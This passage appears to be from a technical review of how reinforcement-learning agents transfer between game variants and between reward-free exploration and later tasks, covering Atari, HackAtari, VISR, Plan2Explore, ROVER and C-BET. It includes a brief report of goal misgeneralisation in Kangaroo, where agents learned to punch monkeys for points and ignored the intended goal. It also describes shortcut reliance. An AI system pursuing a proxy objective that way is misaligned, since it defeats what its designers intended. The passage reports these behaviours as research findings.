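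Comparisons with the specialists are less reliable. When the researchers fine-tuned the basic Space Invaders agent on basic Space Invaders, where there was nothing to transfer, its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. They tried different learning rates and looser limits on update size during fine-tuning, which may explain part of the increase. An agent that overtakes a specialist after fine-tuning may therefore do so because of better training settings.

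Rusu and colleagues tested every specialist on every variant of its game. On many variants, a specialist from another variant did better than the agent trained on the basic game. Playing each episode with one of the three best specialists, chosen at random, gave a median of over 40% of the target specialist's score in all three games. Identifying those three would first take time on the new variant.

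### Breakout under three sets of rules

Breakout's standard, Timed and Breakthru rules are the closest this experiment comes to a change of scoring system. The table gives average scores under each set of rules for the simplest variant, which has a full-width paddle and visible bricks.

| Rules | Basic agent, zero-shot | Basic agent, fine-tuned | From scratch, 10 million steps | From scratch, 200 million steps |
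|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 265 | 342 | 7 | 265 |
| Timed | 117 | 112 | 82 | 72 |
| Breakthru | 317 | 385 | 203 | 386 |

In Timed Breakout, the basic agent reached 163% of the specialists' score without practice. But the specialists were weak, since agents with a twentieth of their training did better. Fine-tuning did not improve the basic agent's score. In Breakthru, where the ball passes through the bricks, the basic agent started at 82% of the specialists' score and caught up with them after fine-tuning.

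Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to find out which changes most affected zero-shot scores. This method compares how much scores vary between groups of variants with how much they vary between agents on the same variant. The three sets of rules had the largest effect, with a ratio of 477 (about 189,000 to 396). The ratio was 182 for the width of the paddle and 178 for extras such as steering the ball or hiding the bricks. But the analysis used raw scores, and specialists also score far more in Breakthru than in Timed Breakout, so part of the effect comes from how many points each set of rules makes available, regardless of transfer.

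The reward that the agents learned from may hardly have changed. According to the researchers' description, players score points in Breakout by knocking out bricks, and clipping makes every brick worth 1. Under the Timed rules the player is supposed to be quick, but an agent that discounts later rewards already has a reason to hit bricks early. Timed Breakout changed the aim and the display, and Breakthru changed the movement of the ball. The good results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do if it had to pursue something it never earned points for.

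The agents did much worse after a change that did not affect the points. Under the standard rules, making the bricks invisible reduced the basic agent's score from 265 to 22. Specialists trained with invisible bricks reached 247, so the variant itself was not much harder. The basic agent scored poorly because it had learned to rely on seeing the bricks.

### Too much practice on one version

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, ran a smaller test with DQN on 13 versions of four games. They trained agents on each basic game for 50 million frames. In Freeway, the agents scored 31 on the basic game but 16 on a version with identical graphics in which some cars sped up and slowed down. Agents trained from scratch on that version scored 30.

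Tests throughout training showed that the Freeway agents overfitted to the basic game. On two of the three unfamiliar versions, their scores rose and then fell as training continued. The early training evidently taught them something general about crossing roads, and the later training fitted their behaviour to one pattern of traffic.

Farebrother and colleagues combined two standard methods for discouraging a network from memorising details. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training, and *L2 regularisation* penalises large weights. Zero-shot scores improved in most versions but usually stayed below those of agents trained from scratch. The methods helped more after fine-tuning, as in the maze game Hero, whose variants start the player at harder levels. The table gives scores after 50 million frames on the new version, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets.

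| Training before the new version | Hero, first harder start | Hero, second harder start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,425 (1,755) | 326 (130) |
| Basic game | 497 (363) | 93 (26) |
| Basic game, with regularisation | 4,105 (2,193) | 211 (101) |

Agents trained first on the basic game without regularisation did worse than agents trained from scratch. The results for the first harder start vary too much between runs to be conclusive. Those for the second are clearer, and even the regularised agents did worse there on average than agents trained from scratch. Hero awards points the same way in all three versions, so negative transfer can occur without a change in scoring.

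The researchers also tried keeping only the early layers, which process the image, and replacing the later layers, which turn features into values. Keeping the whole network gave a higher score in eight of nine versions. The exception was the second harder start in Hero, where keeping only the image layers raised the score from 211 to 455, above the agents trained from scratch. The old value estimates seem to have helped in most of these versions and hurt in that one. They would probably hurt more often if the points had changed too, since the value layers depend most directly on the score.

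Farebrother and colleagues tried to produce more adaptable agents by training on several versions of a game. They used *meta-learning* methods, which use a range of tasks to find starting weights that adapt quickly to a new one, but got no positive results on these games. They also noted few known successes in using knowledge from one Atari game to learn a different one.

### Easier games, lower scores

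A low score on a harder variant is difficult to interpret, because the agent may have learned the right things but found the new version too hard. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, avoided this problem by making games easier. They had no access to the games' source code, so they identified which cells of the console's memory store details such as a car's position, and overwrote those cells while the game ran. Their collection of modified games later grew to more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

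In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained for 200 million frames and tested them on about 30 of these variations without further training. They compared several algorithms, including PPO and IMPALA, two widely used methods that adjust the policy directly. Each entry below gives the typical score on the original game, then the score on the altered one.

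| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
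| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Bowling, pins moved to the top | 34 → 41 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |

A few scores rose, as in Bowling, but most fell sharply. IMPALA handled the changes better than the other algorithms in several games, but it still lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested with people.

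For the human comparison, 128 people each played one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Average performance improved in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, though less than the agents' did.

The comparison somewhat favours the human players. They always played the altered version last, after more practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' networks were frozen. The agents also started with higher scores, so their scores could drop further. In the smaller human study by Delfosse and colleagues, people averaged −13.7 on ordinary Pong and −12.2 against the opponent that stands still. A PPO agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, about the human level. But practice and high starting scores can't explain why an agent that crosses a busy road fails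 to cross one where nothing moves.

### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Blüml and colleagues attribute the failures to *shortcuts*, meaning cues that happen to coincide with the right action during training. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the position of that paddle. This earns as many points as watching the ball, so training on the score doesn't favor either method. When the opponent stops moving, the cue becomes misleading and the agent misses the ball.

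This would be hard to detect by watching the agent play the ordinary game. Researchers can map the parts of the screen that influence a network's decisions, and for Pong these maps highlight the ball and both paddles. The maps don't show how the agent uses each object, though a viewer might conclude from them that it understands the game. Researchers can find out how it uses the objects by changing the opponent's behaviour.

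The evidence for a shortcut is strongest in Pong, where the researchers can identify the cue and remove it. In other games, a drop in score shows only that the agent depended on something that changed. For example, a network that has never seen a red ball may fail to recognise it, which is a different problem from following the wrong object. Blüml and colleagues partly separated these problems by testing agents that receive the positions and types of objects instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did. The most robust agents, which used a readable tree of rules to make decisions, lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games.

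None of the agents in these comparisons had trained on curiosity alone, so the results don't show whether leaving out the score would prevent shortcuts. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because the opponent's paddle would be just as useful to an agent that prolongs rallies for novelty. A model that predicts the next frame would need to represent the ball, but a policy trained alongside it could still rely on the paddle as the easier cue.

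### When the usual points run out

Some of the simplifications also effectively change the scoring, because they remove the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys brought 4.5 times as many points as the goal described in the game's manual, and agents learned to stay and fight. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal. Removing the monkeys makes the way to the joey safe, but an agent trained to punch has no practice in getting there.

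Habits learned in the original games are only part of the difficulty. Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents directly on nine altered games, for 10 million frames each. For four of these games, the table compares the new agents with agents trained on the originals and with small groups of human players.

| Altered game | PPO trained on the original | PPO trained on the altered game | People who practised the original |
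|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | −12.6 | 18.1 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 456 | 2,228 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 0 | 0 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

Agents could learn the altered versions of Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, so the low scores in the first column reflect poor transfer. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained only on the altered versions scored 0. A player pressing buttons at random also scored 0 in both games, so the agents probably never found the remaining points, such as those for collecting fruit or reaching the joey in Kangaroo. When the researchers let the kangaroo start on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, agents learned to finish. A habit of exploring might fix this kind of failure, but better knowledge of the old scoring would not.

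In the altered version of Bank Heist, robbing a bank earns more points, but police cars now chase the player constantly. Blüml and colleagues tested five algorithms, and all of them scored 0, down from between 388 and 1,319 on the original. Because the two changes were made together, it is impossible to tell how much of the failure, if any, was due to the new points.

Training on an easier version of a game can also prepare agents for the original. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on Freeway using C51, another descendant of DQN. When the agents had to choose an action on every frame, they failed to learn within 10 million steps because they almost never reached the far side by chance. With the cars stopped, they found the reward in under a million steps. After 7 million steps on this version, they learned to avoid moving cars within 3 million more. Crossing the road earned a point in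 both versions, so what the agents had learned about the value of reaching the top still applied when the cars moved.

HackAtari also lets researchers replace the reward without changing the game, which would be the cleanest test of a new scoring system. Delfosse and colleagues did this in Seaquest, using a reward function written by a language model to reward rescuing divers, and PPO agents learned from it. But they trained these agents on the new reward from the start, without first training them to shoot for points. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn the new scoring system, but not whether experience with the old one would have helped or hindered them.

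## Training without a score first, then learning one

To measure the value of score-free training directly, researchers can let an agent spend a long time in a game with the points hidden, then reveal them and see how fast it learns. Pathak and colleagues did this for a single task in Doom. From 2019 onwards, researchers did it across the Atari games, in a survival game and with simulated robot arms. Pre-training helped most when the environment stayed the same, and the size of the benefit depended on which parts of the agent were kept for the second phase.

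### The Atari protocol

Hansen, Dabney and colleagues set up the Atari version in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019). An agent plays one of 57 games for 250 million steps without seeing any reward, then plays the same game for 100,000 steps with the reward visible. The design imitates a test from image recognition, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures and then receives a small share of the labels.

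Hansen and colleagues assume that experience needs to be limited only once there is a task to perform. That assumption suits cases when one long period of exploration will serve many later tasks. It also means that an agent trained only for the 100,000 steps with reward has seen far less of the game, so beating it is a modest achievement.

The graphics, controls and dynamics are identical in both phases, so the protocol tests only a change of reward. Hansen and colleagues compared their agent with agents that never saw a reward, agents that learned from a small amount of rewarded play, and other two-phase agents. They did not include an agent trained on a different scoring system for the same game during the 250 million steps, which would have isolated the effect of leaving out the score. A good result therefore shows that the first phase taught something useful, but not that it taught more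 than another score would have.

### VISR: practising many invented scores

The VISR method trains one policy to behave in many different ways. The program gives the policy a random list of numbers $\mathbf{w}$, the *task vector*. A second network, the *discriminator*, predicts $\mathbf{w}$ from the states that the agent reaches. The agent receives an intrinsic reward when the prediction is good, so it learns to behave recognisably differently for each vector.

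The discriminator converts each state into a list of features $\phi(s)$, as long as the task vector, and Hansen and colleagues built it so that the intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of those features:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(s) = \phi(s) \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

Each task vector is an invented scoring system, and the agent practises on many of them. Once the game's real score is available, the agent only has to find the weights that best reproduce it, which is an ordinary regression problem.

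Suppose two features have the values (1, 0) at the right edge of the screen and (0, 1) at the top. In the second phase, the agent finds that reaching the right edge scores 3 points and reaching the top scores 4. The weights are therefore (3, 4), which point in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8), and the agent has already practised a policy for that vector. VISR calculates the new values without learning them from scratch by using *successor features*, which store what a policy will encounter separately from how much that scores. It also evaluates the policies for several similar task vectors under the new weights, and in each state takes the action with the highest value under any of these policies.

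VISR is limited because it fixes its features before it receives any points. Its training objective favours features the agent can control, on the assumption that any reasonable task will reward something the agent can control. If a game awards points for something the features leave out, no choice of weights will reproduce its score. The regression also needs some points, so an agent that earns none in 100,000 steps learns nothing about the weights.

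VISR beat all the baselines overall but reached human-level scores in only 12 of the 57 games. *APS* (2021) attributes its limits to inefficient exploration. The discriminator rewards the agent for behaviour that reveals its task vector, which the agent can often do without going far. If it can signal different task vectors by standing in different corners of the first room, the reward gives it little reason to leave.

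### APT: looking for unfamiliar frames

In *Behavior from the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) rewarded exploration more directly. Their method, APT, converts each frame into an embedding and gives a larger reward the further that embedding is from its nearest neighbours among the other frames the agent has seen. The agent therefore moves towards parts of the game it has seen less of. This approximately maximises the entropy of the frames, the quantity that Matusch and colleagues found to correlate well with human play.

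APT learns the embedding by *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to place matching inputs close together and different ones far apart. The embedding matters because distances between raw pixels can be misleading. A flashing background changes many pixels, while a key disappearing from the screen changes only a few.

APT explores more widely than VISR, but it doesn't provide task vectors, so the agent has to learn the new score by fine-tuning. *APS* combines APT's exploration with VISR's quick inference of the task.

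### Keeping the old policy out of harm's way

Fine-tuning changes the network from the start of the second phase. If the first point is hard to reach, the agent may lose its exploratory behaviour before that behaviour has led it there. A similar loss occurred on the third Mario level in Pathak and colleagues' experiment, after the curiosity reward had run out.

Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, therefore keep the pre-trained policy as a behaviour that the new agent can hand control to when that is useful. The agent learns about the score separately, so this learning doesn't overwrite the old policy. Even after thousands of unsuccessful games, the agent can still use the old policy to cross several rooms.

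This kind of transfer differs from loading old weights. An exploratory policy may be bad at earning a game's points but still be the quickest way to find them, and the new agent can stop using the old policy once it knows a better way to score. The old policy is of little use, though, if it never gets near the points.

### Planning with a model learned before the score

A world model of the dynamics should transfer to a new score better than a policy does, because the score isn't part of it. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) built on this with an agent called Plan2Explore. Its curiosity reward is the disagreement between several forward models, and it plans inside its world model to find actions that should lead to high disagreement. This lets it head for places where it expects to learn something, whereas an ordinary curious agent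 gets no reward for a surprise until it happens to find one.

Once the researchers reveal a task, the agent trains a new policy inside the world model, with little or no further play. This approach has some theoretical support. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Jin and colleagues that reward-free exploration can collect enough data to compute near-optimal policies for any reward specified afterwards. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and games of fixed maximum length, where an agent can record every state separately instead of generalising from pixels.

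Plan2Explore has to label its recorded experience with the new reward, as Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*. Many games don't provide a way to do this. It is easy if the researchers can supply a formula for the reward, but if the agent sees points only when it earns them, its old recordings remain unlabelled.

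### Policy or world model?

Walker and colleagues tested agents that had to discover the new reward by playing. Their main agent, a variant of MuZero, learns a world model and searches through possible action sequences before acting. They compared it with a *model-free* agent, which estimates the value of actions without predicting their consequences. Both agents first explored using random network distillation, the curiosity reward based on imitating a fixed random network, and then trained on the task reward alone.

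The first test was Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with a new map in every game. In each game, the agent gets a point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as gathering a resource or making a tool. It also has to stay healthy. Agents explored for 150 million steps without this reward and then learned from it for 1 million steps.

Researchers judge Crafter agents partly by a score that favours unlocking a wide range of achievements. The score is a variant of the geometric mean, taken over the percentage of games in which the agent unlocked each achievement. With only two achievements, success rates of 50% and 50% would give a score of 50, while 100% and 0% would give about 9. The score covers every game played during the million steps, whereas the last column shows the reward the agent was earning by the end.

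| First phase | Second phase | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| None | DreamerV3, another model-based agent | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| Human experts | | 50.5 | 14.3 |

Pre-training nearly quadrupled the MuZero agent's score and raised its final reward by about half. The pre-trained agent also outperformed DreamerV3, although DreamerV3 did not have the 150 million steps of pre-training. Exploring with the model-free agent helped much less. Walker and colleagues describe the fully model-free combination as the worst, but in their table it is not the worst on either measure.

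The agent that explored with a model and continued without one had the second-highest score among the MuZero and model-free agents but the lowest final reward. Early successes count towards the score but not the final reward, so the agent may have started the second phase with useful habits and then lost them. That would fit Campos and colleagues' worry about fine-tuning, though the two numbers alone can't confirm it.

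To find out which parts of the agent mattered, Walker and colleagues transferred more and more of them to the second phase and reset the rest. They began with the network that processes the image. Adding the old reward and value estimates made no visible difference, which makes sense because those estimates concerned novelty, not achievements. Adding the old policy clearly improved performance. Adding the world model improved it further, as did adding the layers that read predictions from that model.

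The old policy helps because MuZero uses it to decide which branches of its search to examine. If the policy has learned that collecting wood is worth considering, the search finds plans involving wood sooner. Walker and colleagues suggest that methods like Plan2Explore, which transfer only the model, might benefit from transferring the policy as well. They didn't test the opposite combination, a transferred model with a fresh policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the transferred model helps on its own.

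### When the target changes more than the reward

In the second test, RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm performs nine tasks at a desk. The objects and physics were the same in both phases, and only the reward was new. Pre-training made the agent learn faster but didn't improve its final success rate. The speedup was clearer on harder tasks, such as lifting a ball or putting a block on a shelf, than on easy ones, such as pressing a green button or opening a drawer, which an agent can learn quickly from scratch.

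Walker and colleagues also checked whether pre-training helped most with the tasks that the agent had already performed by chance while exploring, and found no such correlation. This bears on the earlier question of whether pre-training helps only when seeking novelty also leads to points. If so, the agent should have gained most on those tasks. In RoboDesk, exploration seems to have taught the agent something about handling objects that was useful even for tasks it had rarely completed.

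The third test, Meta-World, also changed the environment. The agents explored ten robot tasks without reward and then had to learn five others with the same arm but unfamiliar objects. The model-based agent had only a small advantage over an agent trained from scratch, for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Agents that had explored without a model did worse than agents trained from scratch, which is known as negative transfer.

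Walker and colleagues think that most likely only the knowledge of the arm carried over, and that this wasn't enough. Crafter's maps were also new in every game, but the same generator had produced the maps in the first phase, so the rules and objects were familiar. The researchers suspect that this variety partly explains Crafter's stronger results. In these tests, a change of reward was therefore much less of an obstacle than a change of objects, even though the agents had never seen the reward before.

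### Behaviours that appear and vanish

The experiments so far use the policy the agent has when the first phase ends. The curiosity reward keeps changing during training, so that policy may not be the best one the agent had. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* that useful behaviours appear during curiosity training and later vanish. Once the agent can predict the result of lifting an object, it gets no more reward for lifting, and later training on other behaviours can overwrite the skill.

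What transfers therefore depends partly on when the researcher stops training. Saving copies of the policy during training would preserve more of what the agent learned, but without a score, researchers can't easily tell which copies are worth keeping.

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* that a curious agent may visit every room of a building during training and still end up with a policy that visits only one. Suppose the building has four rooms, and the agent spends a quarter of its training in each, always staying in the room that is currently the most novel. Its recorded experience covers the building evenly, but its policy at any given moment covers only one room.

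An agent whose final policy stays in the fourth room will rarely find a prize in the first. This matters a great deal if points appear only during play, but less if researchers can label old recordings with a new reward, because the recordings contain all four rooms.

Most curiosity rewards fade as places become familiar, so the policy shifts toward less familiar ones. Under random network distillation, the prediction network may then forget the earlier rooms, which raises their reward again and sends the agent back to them in a cycle. Entropy methods such as APT can have a similar problem, because the places that count as underrepresented change with the agent's record of visits.

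### A policy that keeps covering the whole map

Pratticò and colleagues' alternative, ROVER, measures the coverage of a single policy. For each state $x$, it estimates the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends there,

$$d^\pi(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(x_t = x)$$

and looks for the policy that makes the sum of squares as small as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x d^\pi(x)^2$$

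This sum is the probability that two states drawn at random from the policy's visits are the same. With four rooms, a policy that always stays in one room has $J = 1$, and a policy that divides its time equally among them has $J = 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$, the lowest possible value. For images, ROVER learns an embedding and treats similar-looking states as partly the same.

ROVER calculates the shares with a world model, which is unreliable where there are no data. The model's prediction for an unexplored action is close to zero, which in the formula would mean no crowding. The policy would then move to unknown areas and abandon known ones. To prevent this, ROVER adds an imaginary *sink* state that absorbs all the time the model can't account for. If that share of time is $m$, the objective increases by $\varepsilon^2 m^2$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how cautious the agent is.

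In a deliberately harsh demonstration, the model learned only from the latest batch of experience. Without the sink, the policy kept moving back and forth among the first few rooms, but with it, the policy expanded into new rooms and continued to visit the old ones. The sink mattered less when the model learned from a large batch that probably included most past experience. The agent then explored quickly even with $\varepsilon = 0$, while a very large $\varepsilon$ stopped it from exploring.

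The researchers tested ROVER in mazes and rows of rooms with roughly 100 to 130 positions, where the agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. ROVER covered every position sooner than the other methods, and its final policy could cover them all again with about a tenth as much play. In a two-room test, an agent that started from ROVER's policy learned faster than agents that started from the other methods' policies or from scratch.

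They also gave each method's recorded experience to a separate agent that learned from it without playing. The table shows how many steps that agent then took to reach a goal in a row of five rooms, where 300 means it never arrived.

| Source of the recordings | Goal in room 2 | Goal in room 4 | Goal in room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Random network distillation | 11 | 300 | 300 |
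| APT | 11 | 300 | 300 |
| CIC, which learns distinct skills as VISR does | 11 | 21 | 300 |
| ROVER | 11 | 21 | 26 |

These results come from training with CQL, a learning algorithm that avoids actions with little support in the data. With another algorithm, DDPG, CIC's recordings gave better average results than ROVER's for the two most distant goals, although the results varied widely. Pratticò and colleagues explain that CIC spreads its visits more evenly, while ROVER repeatedly travels the routes from the start to the distant rooms. That repetition helps a cautious algorithm like CQL. Which exploration method prepares an agent better therefore depends partly on how the agent learns afterwards.

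Exploring the five-room map to the researchers' 95% target took about 7,800 steps, or 72 for each possible goal position. That much exploration is easy to justify if the agent will later have to find many different goals, but less so for a single nearby one. The researchers designed these maps to expose the weaknesses of earlier methods, and they present the experiments as a diagnosis, not as proof that ROVER would work in complex games. All the tasks rewarded reaching a place, and covering a map evenly is less clearly good preparation for a game that awards points for timing or for defending one spot.

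### Empowerment as preparation

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) trained agents to seek places with many options. The agents' reward was empowerment, an agent's influence over what happens next. In a game without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a set number of steps. An agent that can move in four directions or wait can reach five positions in one step from the middle of an open room, which gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. From a corner it can reach only three, which gives 1.6 bits.

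This reward belongs to the place itself and doesn't fade with familiarity, so it avoids the cycle of interest and boredom. The difficulty is choosing how far to look ahead. Over 32 steps, the agent could reach almost every position in Schneider and colleagues' small map from almost anywhere, so nearly all positions received the same reward. Their solution adds up the empowerment for every horizon and gives longer ones less weight:

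$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{k+1}$ is the empowerment over $k+1$ steps, $H$ is the length of a game and $\lambda$ is 0.95. After pre-training, the researchers trained the agents to reach a particular position on the same map. Pre-trained agents learned faster than agents trained from scratch when they used REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy directly, or a basic actor-critic method, which also learns a value function. Pre-trained DQN agents also learned faster and reached somewhat better results, while PPO agents showed no clear improvement.

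Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment makes learning less erratic, so algorithms that are already stable have less to gain from it. But the tasks also differed. The DQN and PPO agents received an image that included the goal, whereas the simpler agents were given only their own position and had to find the goal through its reward. Practice at staying near the centre may help more when an agent hasn't been shown the goal.

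Schneider and colleagues found that a policy pre-trained to seek out highly empowered places prepared agents better than one that, by their account, visits every state equally often. Even coverage was still better than no pre-training. Highly empowered places are well connected, so starting from one shortens the average journey when the goal could be anywhere. This result counts against even coverage, but it doesn't settle which objective is better, because the work supporting even coverage used different maps and algorithms. Schneider and colleagues also calculated empowerment for every position in advance, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder for a game seen only through its pixels.

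### When nobody announces the second phase

In all of these experiments, the researchers decide when exploration ends and the task begins. They switch the objective, load the chosen parts of the network and start training again. An agent in an unfamiliar game might have to notice by itself that something has begun to earn points.

Meinert and colleagues examine this in their review of *continual* reinforcement learning, the study of agents that keep learning throughout one uninterrupted interaction. They propose ten desirable properties for such agents. The seventh, D7, is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills without the reward that later makes them useful, and to apply them efficiently when that reward appears in the same interaction. The agent may earn other rewards in the meantime, as long as the later task's reward didn't shape what it learned.

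Training without a score first is modelled on an animal experiment. The psychologist Edward Tolman described rats that explored a maze without finding food. When food appeared, their performance improved abruptly and soon approached that of rats that had received food from the beginning. The rats had evidently learned the layout earlier, although their behaviour had not shown it.

The review finds no published evidence of an agent that keeps learning without a score, retains what it has learned within a limited memory, and transfers it when a new reward appears unannounced. VISR, APS and Plan2Explore all do their training without a score in a separate first phase. The closest case the review discusses is Continual-Dreamer, which combines exploration like Plan2Explore's with selective replay of old experience across a series of tasks. But it receives the task reward alongside its curiosity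 reward, so its results don't show whether knowledge gained without a task's reward helped it later. Its environment also restarts between games.

Meinert and colleagues say that a convincing test would need a matched agent without the relevant earlier experience, because an agent that improves quickly after points appear may just be good at learning from points. They would also require researchers to state which rewards were active during the earlier learning and what knowledge they had built into the agent. For example, some well-known demonstrations of reward-free skills had the agent focus on its position on the map, which helps considerably when the later task is to reach a place.

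## Exploration learned in some environments and used in others

When Walker and colleagues moved agents to unfamiliar objects, the agents gained little or nothing from having explored elsewhere. A habit of picking up keys and trying doors might still help an agent in a new building, even though a map of the old one would not. Several groups have tried to transfer such habits between grid worlds, scanned apartments and computer-generated game levels. Pathak and colleagues had already moved their Mario agents to new levels, but they still used curiosity as the reward there.

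### Rewarding rare changes

Because curiosity rewards fade, an agent that has handled hundreds of keys in one building earns almost nothing for picking up another, and its training stops favouring a habit that it may need in the next building. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, proposed a reward intended to preserve such habits. Their method, C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer), rewards the agent for reaching rare states by causing rare changes:

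$$r(s, a, s') = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

Here $N(s')$ is how often the agent has seen the view it arrives at, and $N(c)$ is how often it has seen the same change $c$. The program calculates the change by comparing panoramic views from before and after the action, so turning on the spot doesn't count as a change.

Suppose the agent steps forward to a view it has seen 10 times, and the step causes a change it has seen 990 times. The reward is 1/1,000. If it reaches an equally familiar view by picking up a key, a change it has seen only 10 times, the reward is 1/20. The reward is 1 divided by the sum of the two counts, so a high count of either keeps it low.

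Both counts grow during training, so the reward would eventually vanish, as curiosity did on the third Mario level. Resetting the counts at the start of every game would prevent this, but the agent might then never learn to visit some states. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent starts at A and can go either to D, where it must stay, or to B, from which it can move back and forth to C. With fresh counts in every game, alternating between B and C always earns more reward than staying at D, so the agent never learns to visit D. C-BET instead resets the counts at random moments, on average once every 1,000 steps in the experiments.

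### Adding an old habit to a new policy

In the first phase, the agent learns to explore using this reward alone. Its network gives each action a preference, $f_i$, and a function called softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. For a new task, the researchers freeze this network and train a second one, $f_e$, on the task's reward. The agent acts on the sum of the two:

$$\pi(s, a) = \text{softmax}\left(f_i(s, a) + f_e(s, a)\right)$$

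Suppose an agent facing a key has only two options, and the frozen network gives "pick up" a preference of 2 and "turn left" a preference of 0. While the new network's preferences are close to zero, the agent picks up the key about 88% of the time. If picking up the key wastes time, the new network can learn a preference of −3 for it, which brings the total to −1 and the probability down to about 27%.

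Training on the task cannot erase the old habit, but it has to outweigh that habit wherever the habit is unhelpful. The researchers leave out the old value function so that the agent's new value estimates are based only on the task's reward.

### C-BET in grid worlds and apartments

MiniGrid is a collection of small worlds made of square cells. The agent sees the 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it and can move, turn, and pick up, drop or open things. The layout changes with every game, and the agent earns a reward only for completing the task.

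C-BET agents practised for 50 million steps without a task, either in one type of world or in three. Together, the three contained locked and unlocked doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agents then learned ten tasks, such as unlocking a door, crossing six rooms or finding a key hidden in a box. Two of the ten were set in worlds used for practice, which leaves eight new ones. This count follows the list in the appendix to *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, but the main text gives seven.

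Parisi and colleagues compared C-BET with four other intrinsic rewards: visit counts, random network distillation, inverse-dynamics curiosity and RIDE, which rewards actions that greatly change the embedding of what the agent sees. They also trained agents from scratch on each intrinsic reward together with the task reward.

After practice in three types of world, C-BET agents started most tasks with a nearly optimal policy. C-BET was also the only method that learned the hardest task, which involves moving balls away from doors and finding keys in boxes. The three rewards that rely on prediction models led to negative transfer, meaning that agents using them learned better from scratch than after practice on all but the two easiest tasks. The researchers explain that the models soon learned to predict these simple worlds, so the rewards ran out before the agents had learned to explore.

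No method learned the largest task, a long series of rooms. The frozen C-BET policy sometimes reached the goal there before any training on the task, but adding an untrained second network disrupted this behaviour, so freezing a policy doesn't fully preserve what it does.

The visit-count agents in the main comparison never reset their counts, so it is hard to tell how much the reward for changes contributed. The appendix separates the effect of that reward from the effect of resets. Before training on the tasks, C-BET agents completed them in 34% of games on average, compared with 28% for agents rewarded for rare states with counts reset at random and 18% for agents rewarded only for rare changes. Visit counts with resets could therefore provide much of the benefit.

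The practice environment also affected the results, sometimes unexpectedly. After practising only in rooms with unlocked doors, C-BET agents completed 11% of games and visit-count agents with resets completed 10%. When the practice rooms also contained a ball that changed colour at random whenever the agent pressed "drop", a small version of the noisy television, the C-BET result fell slightly but the visit-count result rose to 18%. The visit-count agents had spent 29% of their actions on the button that opens and closes doors, but after the ball was added they spent only 7% on it and walked more, which happened to suit the new tasks.

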